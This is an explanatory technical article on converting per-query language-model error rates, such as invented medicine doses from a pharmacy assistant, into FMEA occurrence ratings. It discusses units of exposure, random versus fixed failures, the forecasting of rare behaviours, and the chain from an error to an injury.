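# Mapping per-query language-model error probabilities onto FMEA occurrence scales

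## What failure mode and effects analysis is, and what its ratings are

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a product or process can go wrong, work out the effects of each, and decide which to deal with first, preferably while the design can still change. They record the analysis in a worksheet with one row for each failure mode, meaning one specific way the system fails to do what it should. The team gives each failure mode three whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst: severity (S) for how bad the effect is, occurrence (O) for how often the failure occurs, and detection (D) for how likely the failure is to escape detection.

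Engineers devised these scales for manufactured parts. A language model, the kind of program that writes a chat assistant's answers, can fail on any query and may answer millions a day. Anyone who fills in an FMEA for one has to decide which occurrence rating to give, say, one wrong answer in 2,000, and what that rating means.

### Mode, cause and effect

An FMEA worksheet records a failure mode, its cause and its effect separately. Renu (2025), in *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*, illustrates the distinction with the Takata airbag. The failure mode was an explosion of the inflator, the metal device whose gas fills the bag. The cause was an unsuitable chemical, which reacted explosively after long exposure to heat. The effect was that metal shards flew towards the passenger. Nobody foresaw this during design, and 67 million airbags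 were recalled, with 26 reported deaths.

The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the American military standard for the method, defines a failure mode as the way a failure is observed. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide to that standard, gives the example of a transistor in which the open circuit is the failure mode and the hidden crack in the chip is the mechanism. This definition suits language models rather well, because their developers can seldom trace a wrong answer to a particular fault inside the model, but anyone with the right document can see that the answer is wrong.

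### One row of a worksheet

Suppose a pharmacy puts an assistant on its website. A customer asks about a medicine, a search program fetches a page of the medicine's leaflet, and a language model writes an answer from that page. One row of the pharmacy's FMEA might look like this (the ratings are invented).

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Answer customers' questions about a medicine from its leaflet |
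| Failure mode | The answer gives a maximum daily dose that the leaflet does not contain |
| Cause | The search program fetches a page without the dose, and the model supplies a plausible figure |
| Effect | The customer relies on the figure and takes too much |
| Controls | Prevention: an instruction to decline when the page has no dose. Detection: a program that compares each number in the answer with the leaflet |
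| Severity (S) | 9 |
| Occurrence (O) | 5 |
| Detection (D) | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 5 × 4 = 180 |

The failure mode in this row is a hallucination, which is output that the model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. A dose that is not in the leaflet counts as a failure here even if it is correct, because the assistant's function is to answer from the leaflet.

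Severity rates the effect of a failure. The Department of Defense requires the analyst to trace each failure from its local effect (a wrong figure in the text) to its end effect (an overdose), and to classify it by the worst consequence that could result. The row therefore has a severity of 9, even though most customers who read a wrong dose would come to no harm.

In Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain*, reliability engineer Carl Carlson defines the occurrence rating as a number for how likely an item is to have both the failure mode and its cause. It covers the item's design life in a design FMEA and the production period in a process FMEA. The team looks up the likelihood in an agreed table and takes the higher rating if its estimate falls between two. In one of Carlson's worked examples, a power-steering pump has too little outlet pressure. He puts failures from one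 cause at 1 in 2,000 and rates their occurrence 5. The pharmacy's row takes its rating of 5 from this example, assuming that 1 answer in 2,000 contains an invented dose. The same rate could get a different rating in another table.

Carlson notes that most FMEA standards attach the occurrence rating to the cause rather than to the failure mode as a whole. If a cable can break through corrosion or fatigue, it helps to know which is more likely, because the remedies differ. Causes are harder to separate for a language model. An evaluator who reads the answers can count the invented doses, but may be unable to tell whether the search program fetched the wrong page or the model misread the right one. Rating the occurrence of the failure mode over all its causes is simpler and better reflects what the evaluator knows.

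Prevention controls lower the occurrence rating, while detection controls affect the detection rating. The detection rating concerns the chance of catching a defect before the part leaves the plant or, for the assistant, of catching the wrong dose before the customer sees it. Under the Reliability Analysis Center's instructions, the analyst estimates occurrence as if no check caught anything before it reached the customer. The occurrence rating of 5 in the row therefore covers all the answers the model writes, including those that the comparison with the leaflet would stop. If a team measured occurrence only from the answers its customers received and also gave itself a good detection rating, it would count the same check twice.

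The risk priority number (RPN) is the product S × O × D and ranges from 1 to 1,000. Teams use it to rank failure modes, take corrective action on those with the highest RPNs first, and then rate them again. If a better instruction lowered the occurrence rating in the pharmacy's row from 5 to 3, the RPN would fall from 180 to 108. Engineers have long questioned this arithmetic. AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2008), the manual from Chrysler, Ford and General Motors for their suppliers, advises against using the RPN as the primary means of assessing risk.

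### Where the method and its denominators came from

*75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) found that writers disagree about where FMEA began. The Reliability Analysis Center credits NASA. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* traces it to the US military in the 1940s and a written procedure, MIL-P-1629, in 1949. The military claim seems better supported, because MIL-P-1629 predates NASA. The method then spread to aerospace and to cars, and Barsalou places it at both Ford and Toyota before 1977. The three big American carmakers published a joint manual in 1993 through the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), and *Why SAE J1739?* (Carlson, McCullen and Miller, 1995) presented the industry standard that replaced it. Further editions of the AIAG manual came out in 1995, 2001 and 2008.

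The Department of Defense's version used four categories of severity, from catastrophic to minor, and five levels of probability, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely", instead of ratings from 1 to 10. The probability levels were for analysts who had no failure rates. Analysts who did have failure rates calculated with them directly, in failures per million hours of operation. Each level was a share of the item's overall probability of failure, and the Reliability Analysis Center objected that analysts who use the levels don't know that overall probability.

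The 1993 guide gives the 1-to-10 scales under process FMEA, which examines the steps of manufacturing and was still presented there as a new method. Under the guide, analysts could choose how many failures went with each rating, provided they kept the same choice throughout the analysis. The car industry's tables specify the failure rate for each rating, in failures per thousand or per million parts. They probably use those units because inspectors at the end of a line can count good and bad pieces, and a decent process makes so few bad ones that a rate per thousand or per million is easier to read than a long decimal.

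Software fitted this scheme badly, and the Department of Defense excluded it from the 1980 standard. In a comment on the Accendo Reliability article, a reader with experience of software FMEAs argues that the occurrence rating for a bug should always be 10, because a program that takes the faulty path fails every time. Carlson disagrees. He says the rating concerns how likely the failure and its cause are to be present during the product's life, and he has seen both high and low ratings for software. His answer also applies to language models. The reader's argument is weaker there because a model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on another.

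Interest in using the method on AI is more recent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes FMEA among the classical techniques that developers could adapt to advanced AI. The paper uses "semi-quantitative" for methods that assign numbers to otherwise qualitative assessments. The term fits the severity rating in the pharmacy's row well but the occurrence rating less well, because the team can measure how often the assistant invents a dose before converting that measurement to a number from 1 to 10.

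### What kind of number a rating is

The digits 1 to 10 can count eggs or rank complaints, and what one may do with them depends on the use. The standard account is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). A British committee had argued for seven years over whether sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens proposed counting any assignment of numerals by rule as measurement, and classifying scales by which changes to the numerals would leave the scale as useful as before. Apart from scales whose numerals are only names, like those on football shirts, this gives three kinds.

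On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where the harder of two minerals gets the higher number. Replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 4, 9 would lose no information. Items on such a scale can be compared as greater or less. They also have a meaningful median, because the middle item stays in the middle under any renumbering that keeps the order. Sums, differences and averages have no reliable meaning.

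On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, so temperatures can be subtracted and averaged. Their ratios have no meaning, because the zero point is a convention. The ratio of 20 to 10 degrees Celsius is 2, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, which have a ratio of 1.36.

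A ratio scale has a true zero, and ratios between its values are meaningful too. Length and counts are examples. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet. All the usual arithmetic is valid on a ratio scale, and according to Stevens, it is the only type of scale on which one can properly take logarithms.

By itself, an occurrence rating is ordinal. In the Accendo Reliability article's second example, a hardening process for steel shafts, Carlson rates a frequency of 1 in 100,000 as 3. The pump's frequency of 1 in 2,000 had a rating of 5. The pump's failure is 50 times as frequent, but a reader with only the two ratings cannot work that out from their difference, 2, or their quotient, about 1.7. A table with regular steps could make the differences meaningful, but only to a reader who knows the table. Multiplying ratings, as in the RPN, requires more than meaningful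 differences.

Stevens still allowed that averaging ordinal numbers often leads to fruitful results, though he warned that the averages mislead to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. Some statisticians reject his scheme more broadly. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to guide the design of statistical software and argue that it ignores decades of progress in data analysis. Their objection is a good argument against forbidding a calculation because of how a column is labeled. It is less relevant to the question that matters for FMEA, which is whether the ranking of failure modes would stay the same if the same facts were numbered in a different but equally reasonable way.

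### The probability behind the rating

The per-query probability, p, is the share of queries, in a stated mix, whose answers show the failure mode. If the pharmacy's staff read 40,000 answers from ordinary traffic and find an invented dose in 20 of them, their estimate of p is 20/40,000, or 1 in 2,000. The mix must be stated because the same model can have a different p on a different mix. If only 4,000 of those queries asked about a dose, and all 20 failures were among them, the estimate of p for dose questions alone is 20/4,000, or 1 in 200.

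Unlike the rating, p is on a ratio scale, so zero means that the failure never happens, and 1 in 200 is ten times 1 in 2,000. Small probabilities are easiest to write as powers of ten, such as 10⁻³ for one in a thousand and 10⁻⁶ for one in a million. Each step of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, or a decade. The base-10 logarithm of a number is its exponent when it is written as a power of ten, so the logarithm of 0.001 is −3 and that of 1 in 2,000 is about −3.3. Equal differences between logarithms therefore mean equal ratios between probabilities.

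The failure modes of a language model range in frequency from about one query in ten to one in a million or fewer, a factor of at least 100,000, and there are ten ratings to cover them. Ratings proportional to probability would not distinguish the rarer failures. If one in ten were rated 10, a rating of 1 would mean one in a hundred, and the four orders of magnitude from there down to one in a million would have no ratings of their own.

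Rating occurrence per query instead of per manufactured item adds a problem that respacing the scale can't fix, because the same failure rate can produce failures much faster. A factory that makes 600,000 steering pumps a year, with 1 in 2,000 faulty, produces 300 faulty pumps a year. An assistant that answers 600,000 queries a day, with an invented dose in 1 of 2,000 answers, produces 300 invented doses a day. Carlson's correspondence gives both an occurrence rating of 5.

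## What is counted: parts, hours, demands and queries

An occurrence rating stands for a fraction whose denominator is a count of some unit of exposure. Carlson's rate of 1 in 2,000 counts pumps and the pharmacy's counts answers, but both have a rating of 5, so a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell which unit was used. A language model's failures can be counted per sentence, per query, per conversation or per year of one person's use. This choice alone can change the rating for the same failure of the same model from 4 to 10.

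### Items

The car industry counts items over a production run or a design life. A pump counts as one failure whether it fails the first time the driver turns the wheel or the fifty-thousandth, and the number of turns does not appear in the worksheet.

A language model has no obvious counterpart to the pump. If the item is the model and its life is its time in service, almost every failure mode rates 10. A model that fails on one query in a million and answers 100 million queries before its developer replaces it will fail about 100 times. If the failures are independent, the chance that it never fails is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. A failure mode ten times rarer would also be almost certain to appear. This is close to the argument above that a software bug should always have an occurrence rating of 10. Treating each answer as an item, as a process FMEA treats each part, avoids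 rating almost everything 10. It also fits the way evaluators work, since they read answers and count the bad ones.

### Demands and hours

Engineers who design safety systems use two other units, hours and demands. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, covers safety functions such as the emergency shutdown of a plant. A demand is an event that calls for such a function. A paper from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) on IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry, interprets a demand as a predefined state or event that requires a response.

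Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) lists the three modes of operation in IEC 61508. In low demand mode, a function acts only on demand, at most once a year. In high demand mode, the demands come more than once a year. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. The standard limits the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand for low demand mode, and the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour for the other two. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the limits for the four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest.

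| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand (low demand mode) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand and continuous modes) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen and Rausand explain why the measures differ in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. An emergency shutdown system can stay broken unnoticed for some time, which is harmless until a demand comes, so it is measured by the chance that it is in a failed state at that moment. A railway function that controls the position of a switch is in constant use, and its failure can lead directly to an accident, so it is measured by how often it fails.

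For a rarely used function, the frequency of hazardous events is the probability of failure per demand multiplied by the demand rate. A shutdown system that fails on 1 demand in 100 and receives one demand every ten years allows a hazardous event once every 1,000 years on average. At every level of the table, the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year. The two measures therefore agree for a function with roughly one demand a year, as Analog Devices' *hazardous event rate* points out.

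A query looks most like a demand. Each query is a separate event that requires a response, so the natural measure of failure is the share of queries that go wrong. Failures per hour is a less suitable measure because it doubles when an assistant's traffic doubles, even though the model is no worse.

The likeness has limits, though. One is the rate at which queries arrive. A probability of 10⁻³ per demand falls within level 2. At a single query an hour, however, an assistant with p = 10⁻³ would have 10⁻³ failures an hour, a hundred times the loosest limit in the hourly column. An assistant that answers millions of queries a day does so as its normal operation, which is closer to continuous mode than to low demand mode. (The limits apply only to dangerous failures of safety functions, and few chat assistants perform one.)

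A second difference is that the standard's per-demand figure measures average unavailability, the share of time in which the function could not act if a demand came. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* argues that this differs from the failure probability of a program that always responds but sometimes responds wrongly. If such a program is ready for every demand, its unavailability is 0, whatever share of its responses are wrong. A language model that answers a query with an invented dose was likewise available. Its per-query error probability is a probability per demand in the everyday sense, so an analyst can multiply it by a demand rate, but looking it up in the standard's per-demand column would be a mistake.

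### Converting one unit into another

If a model receives N queries and fails on each with probability p, the expected number of failures is N × p. This holds even if the failures depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

The chance of at least one failure does require independence. One query succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all N succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. While Np is well below 1, the result is close to Np. As Np grows, the chance levels off towards 1, because more and more of the additional failures fall to people who have already had one. For p = 10⁻³, the formulas give these values:

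| Unit of exposure | Queries (N) | Expected failures (Np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| A conversation | 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| A month of regular use | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| A user-year | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| A user-year of heavy use | 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

In the automotive per-thousand table, 1 failure per thousand rates 4 and 100 or more per thousand rate 10. This failure mode therefore rates 4 when counted per query. It rates 10 when counted per user-year, because about 632 users in a thousand encounter the failure at least once. Both ratings are correct. A team that wanted a 4 per user-year would have to reduce p to about one in a million.

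Conversion is harder when answers differ in length. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured how often eight models recommend software packages (ready-made pieces of code) that do not exist. The average number of packages per prompt ranged from about 1 to 12, depending on the model. The study calculated one rate over all packages and another by averaging the rates for each prompt. Suppose one answer lists 2 packages, both real, and another lists 10, of which 5 are invented. The rate over all packages is 5 in 12, or 42%. The average of the two per-prompt rates, 0% and 50%, is 25%. The share of answers with at least one invented package is 50%. In the study, the per-package rate was usually higher than the per-prompt average, because prompts that drew long lists also drew a larger share of invented names.

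Errors can also be counted per alarm the model raises. Kucharski, in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, imagines agents built on language models that check each day's news for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening that day. He assumes they are wrong 1% of the time. The chance of a true alarm on a given day is then 0.1% × 99%, or 0.099%, and the chance of a false alarm is 99.9% × 1%, or 0.999%. False alarms therefore occur on about 1% of days but make up about 91% of all alarms, and the second figure matters more to whoever has to follow up the alarms.

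### Sentences and notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on writing clinical notes from consultation transcripts. The 18 experiments used 25 transcripts each. Two doctors compared every sentence of every note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination.

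But doctors use whole notes, which averaged 29 sentences in the study. If errors were independent, a note of that length would contain at least one hallucination with probability 1 − 0.9853²⁹, or about 35%.

The 450 notes contained 191 sentences with hallucinations, so at most 42% of the notes can contain one, and fewer do if some notes contain several. Hallucinations clustered by experiment. Experiment 5, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, while Experiment 11 produced 3. In Experiment 17, clinicians wrote the notes themselves. The 1.47% figure therefore averages several ways of producing a note and may not describe any one of them. It is also a poor guide to current models, since GPT-4 dates from 2023.

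Asgari and colleagues switched units when they graded how likely an error was, counting per 25 notes. Their "medium" category covers 10% to 60%, and "very low" means under 1%. All the hallucinations in the study come to 10.6 per 25 notes, or 42%, which would be medium. As a share of sentences, they come to 1.47%, which would be low.

Such differences make published rates hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in models and tasks account for some of that range, but differences in denominators may also contribute.

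### Random failures and fixed failures

The formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent. Two hypothetical models, both with p = 10⁻³, illustrate this assumption. The random model has an independent 0.1% chance of failing each time it answers a query. The fixed model always fails on a particular 0.1% of queries and never on the rest.

Both models fail on about one in a thousand queries, so an evaluator who draws fresh queries at random from the traffic cannot tell them apart. A user whose 1,000 queries are drawn the same way has a 63% chance of at least one failure with either model.

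But people repeat questions, and in the extreme case each user asks a single question 1,000 times a year. With the random model, 63% of users still get at least one wrong answer. With the fixed model, 0.1% of users get 1,000 wrong answers each and everyone else gets none. The expected number of failures is one per user in both cases, but on the per-thousand table the rating per user-year is 10 for the random model and 4 for the fixed one.

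The remedies differ too. A user of the random model can almost always get a correct answer by asking again, because the model fails twice in a row on the same query only once in a million times. Asking again never helps a user of the fixed model, but a developer who finds a fixed failure can reproduce it and check whether a repair works.

Ordinary software resembles the fixed model, and IEC 61508 accordingly classes all software failures as systematic instead of random. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* argues that statistics can still be used to analyze these failures, contrary to what some conclude, because the inputs may arrive at random even if the program's response to each is fixed. A failure probability therefore makes sense for both imaginary models.

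Language models seem to fall between two extremes, one where each attempt succeeds or fails independently and one where the task alone determines the outcome. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt the same computer tasks several times. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of single attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the agent would succeed three times in a row on 0.576³, or 19%, of tasks. If the task alone determined the outcome, the figure would be 57.6%. The actual figure was 45.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 70.2% of single attempts succeeded, and the agent succeeded three times in a row on 61.2% of tasks, compared with the 35% expected under independence.

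Over ten attempts at each task, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about 36% of tasks and at least once on about 78%, so it failed every time on about 22% and had mixed results on about 42%. These agents fail hundreds of times as often as once per thousand queries, so the proportions may not hold for rare failures. Still, the results are reason enough to distrust a user-year figure that assumes failures are independent.

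Some prompts cause failures in many different models. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests that no one can fulfill, such as using a package that nobody has published. At least 16 of the models failed on 33 of these requests. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15%. Dasu and colleagues wrote the requests as traps, so the pattern may be weaker in ordinary traffic. Where it holds, checking a query with a second model will help less than expected from the two models' separate failure rates.

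A single p cannot show how much of the failure is random and how much is fixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring outcome consistency, which is whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it repeats a task.

### The average and the worst query

Each query has its own probability of failure, and p is the average of these over the mix of queries. If dose questions grew from a tenth of the pharmacy's traffic to three tenths, p would rise from 1 in 2,000 to 3 in 2,000 with no change in the model. Failure rates can vary widely between kinds of query. In tests by Dasu and colleagues, models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, but wrote code for correctly spelled fictional ones 94% of the time.

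The average is enough for some purposes. If N queries are drawn independently from the mix and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the average, however much the individual probabilities vary. But the average does not show how bad the worst query is, and a small test will probably miss the worst queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method to predict from a few hundred test queries whether a model would show a dangerous behavior among many thousands. They estimated each query's probability of producing the behavior, even where it was tiny, instead of marking one answer per query as a pass or a failure.

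To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Under extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, these points should lie close to a straight line for many distributions. They fit the line and extend it to a share of 1/n, then convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

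They use the extended line to estimate three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest probability among the n queries. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behavior when each query gets one answer. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query.

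Tests of the method on Claude models used requests, written by another model, for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample size (100 to 1,000) and deployment size (10,000 to 90,000), the figure was 72%. Some misses were large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tested method.

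The advantage was greater for behavior frequency, where the average error was about 0.8 decades, compared with between 3.3 and 4.0 for the simpler method. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 decades on average. Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behavior, because many small probabilities add up.

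The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and both drew queries from the same distribution. Real users change what they ask, and people who want to misuse a model adapt to its refusals. A tenfold error can also shift an occurrence rating by more than one step. The method therefore seems more useful for warning that a failure unseen in testing will appear in deployment than for assigning exact ratings.

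### Rating the share or the count

If a failure mode has p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the assistant answers 100 million queries a day, the failure occurs 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year. Carlson's pump is 250 times as likely to be faulty as an answer is to fail in this way, yet the factory in the earlier example made only 300 faulty pumps a year. Some models handle even more queries than this assistant. Jones and colleagues put the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day.

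One argument for rating the probability is that it describes the system. Engineers can use it to compare this month's model with last month's without knowing how many people used either. A better instruction lowers it, but an advertising campaign doesn't change it unless the new customers ask different questions. The car industry's tables also give failures as shares of items. When a reader of the Accendo Reliability article converted a rating into yearly failures, Carlson replied that the rating is a subjective judgment and that the failure rates in the tables are only a guideline.

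But the probability does not reflect growth in traffic. If traffic rises from 10,000 queries a day to 100 million, a failure mode with p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ goes from about 7 failures a year to 200 a day. Its occurrence rating and the rest of its worksheet row stay the same.

Rating the number of errors would show that change. Two hundred invented doses a day need a response however many correct answers the model also gives, even if only some of those doses lead to harm. IEC 61508 offers a precedent by limiting how frequently functions in constant use may fail.

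The count alone does not measure how reliable the system is. An assistant that is wrong once in 50 queries and receives 100 queries a day produces 2 failures a day. That is a hundredth as many as the busy assistant, although each query is 10,000 times as likely to fail. A person who asks the busy assistant 1,000 questions a year has about a 1 in 500 chance of encountering its failure, assuming independence. A count-based scale also stops distinguishing between most failure modes at high volume. At 100 million queries a day, any failure more frequent than one in 100 million queries happens more than once a day on average, so a scale with "daily" at the top would give nearly every known failure mode a 10.

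Within one product, choosing between the probability per query and the number of failures often makes no difference to the ranking, because every probability is multiplied by the same number of queries. The choice matters when an analyst compares products or applies a fixed limit. Rankings can also be wrong when failure modes in the same worksheet have different denominators. Suppose the pharmacy rated invented doses at 1 in 200 dose questions and another failure at 1 in 1,000 queries of any kind. Invented doses would seem five times as frequent as the other failure, although they occur in 1 in 2,000 of all queries, which is half as often. The safest practice is to rate every failure mode per query over the same stated mix and to write the daily number of queries beside the ratings, so that readers can calculate the number of failures.

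## From a wrong answer to a harm

An assistant that writes 300 invented doses a day injures fewer than 300 customers, because some check the figure against the leaflet, some never take the medicine, and many who follow a wrong dose come to no harm. An occurrence rating could refer to the error, to an error that someone acts on, or to the resulting injury or loss. The error can be thousands of times as frequent as the injury, so the choice of event can change the rating more than any improvement to the model would.

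### The chain from error to injury

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant misstates something from the leaflet in 1.5% of its answers. Customers fail to notice 20% of these errors, act on 10% of the ones they miss, and suffer an injury in 1% of the cases where they act. These figures are illustrative. Each is a share of the cases left by the previous step, so they can be multiplied. The ratings below use the two-thirds-decade scale, an example scale on which 1 means a probability below 10⁻⁶ and each further rating raises the upper limit by a factor of 4.64.

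| Event | Probability, given the event before | Running product | Per million answers | Occurrence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer contains an error | 0.015 | 0.015 | 15,000 | 8 |
| The customer does not notice it | 0.2 | 0.003 | 3,000 | 7 |
| The customer acts on it | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 300 | 5 |
| The customer suffers an injury | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 2 |

A team could defend a rating of 8 for the error, 5 for the error that a customer acts on, or 2 for the injury. But a worksheet that mixes these can rank failure modes by occurrence in the wrong order. For example, if the team rated this failure mode by the errors customers act on (5) and another, with an error probability of 0.0015, by all its errors (6), the second would seem more frequent even though its errors are ten times rarer.

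Evaluators can measure the 0.015 by reading answers, but they will usually have to guess the other factors. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology* accepts that analysts must sometimes guess, but warns against making it their main method. If each of the three later factors could be three times too high or too low, the injury figure could be 27 times too high or too low, a difference of more than two ratings, which is a good reason to rate the error instead.

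Multiplying also gives a wrong result if the factors are averages over all errors. A tenfold overdose is dangerous but conspicuous, while a slightly wrong dose is easy to miss and mostly harmless. Suppose half the errors are conspicuous. Customers miss 5% of these and act on them, which causes injury 2% of the time. They miss 35% of the other half, which never cause injury. The average miss rate is still 0.2 and the average injury rate is still 0.01, so multiplying them gives 0.002. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.0005, a quarter as large.

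Some studies have measured more than the first link. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* reports 728 hallucinations, or 3.4 per case, in which the AI agent system OpenManus invented patient statements or measurements on one set of simulated medical cases. A second model blocked 532 of them, and the remaining 196 affected the diagnosis in 149 cases, about 70% of the set. A modified version of the system produced 461 hallucinations, of which 94 got through and affected 77 cases. Hallucinations therefore fell by 37% and affected cases by 48%, so an occurrence rating for hallucinations alone would miss part of the improvement. Because the patients were simulated, the study could measure effects on diagnosis but not injuries.

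### P1 and P2

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm, so the probability of harm is P1 × P2. The distinction suits software because, as Medical Device HQ points out, software causes harm only indirectly, through events outside it.

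If the hazardous situation in the pharmacy example begins when a customer reads an error without noticing it, P1 is 0.003 and P2 is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. If it begins only when the customer acts on the error, P1 is 3 × 10⁻⁴ and P2 is 0.01. The probability of harm is 3 × 10⁻⁶ either way, but the two values of P1 differ by a factor of ten. Two analysts can therefore compare their P1 figures only if they agree on when the hazardous situation begins.

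The standard explains the split in an informative annex, so manufacturers need not use it. In an online discussion among regulatory specialists, Dan O'Leary argued that they never should, because the idea is useful for teaching but not in practice. Bills (2023) argued more mildly in *Probability of Occurrence* that FMEA, like every other risk management tool, is of limited use, and that analysts should keep each tool within its limits. O'Leary's objection has some force when both numbers are guesses. It is weaker for a language model, because evaluators can measure the error rate by reading answers, and keeping that rate separate stops a guess about customers from obscuring it.

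According to the Johner Institute, the 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of software failure rather than measure it, because experts had no agreed way to estimate it. The 2015 edition dropped the requirement. In the pharmacy's chain, that assumption would raise the probability of injury from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and its rating from 2 to 5. The assumption makes little sense when evaluators can count how often a failure occurs.

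### Counting a check twice

The detection rating normally covers checks made before an answer reaches the customer. If a team extends it to include the customer's chance of noticing an error, and also rates occurrence by the errors that customers act on, the factor of 0.2 lowers both ratings.

This mistake is easy to see in probabilities. Unnoticed errors occur in 0.015 × 0.2, or 0.3%, of answers. Counting the customer's check twice gives 0.015 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.06%, which is one-fifth of the correct figure. The mistake is harder to see in ratings, because readers can't tell from a 5 which factors went into it. In *Don't Use Risk Priority Numbers In Your Risk Analysis (ISO 14971)*, Eidel (2025) argues that detection is a probability and should enter the calculation as a number between 0 and 1.

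On the two-thirds-decade scale, a factor of five changes the rating by about one. Without the customer's check, the occurrence figure for errors acted on would be 0.015 × 0.1, or 0.0015, which rates 6 instead of 5. Double-counting a check distorts the rating more when the check is better, and for one that misses only 1 error in 100, it would lower the occurrence rating by three.

Writing out the chain and assigning each factor to only one rating prevents this. BSI's guidance on medical-device software describes much of the work as finding the sequences of events that lead to hazardous situations and the points where something could interrupt them. Each of these points is one factor in the chain. It is easiest to base the occurrence rating on the errors the model writes and count all later checks in the detection rating. If a team instead bases occurrence on the errors customers act on, it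 must exclude from the detection rating any check that the occurrence figure already includes.

### One failure mode, many severities

The rule leaves a mismatch between occurrence and severity. The pharmacy's worksheet has a severity of 9 because an overdose can be very serious. If the occurrence rating counts every error, the row combines the severity of the worst outcome with the frequency of all outcomes. In the illustrative chain, only 1 error in 5,000 leads to any injury.

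A single kind of harm can vary in severity. Casus Consulting gives the example of a burn, which may be first-, second- or third-degree. The harm from an invented dose varies more, because it depends on the medicine, the size of the error and the customer's health. A team could rate the average severity instead of the worst, but that would hide the rare serious cases. This would matter less if serious errors were a roughly constant share of all errors, because the total error rate would then be enough to compare models.

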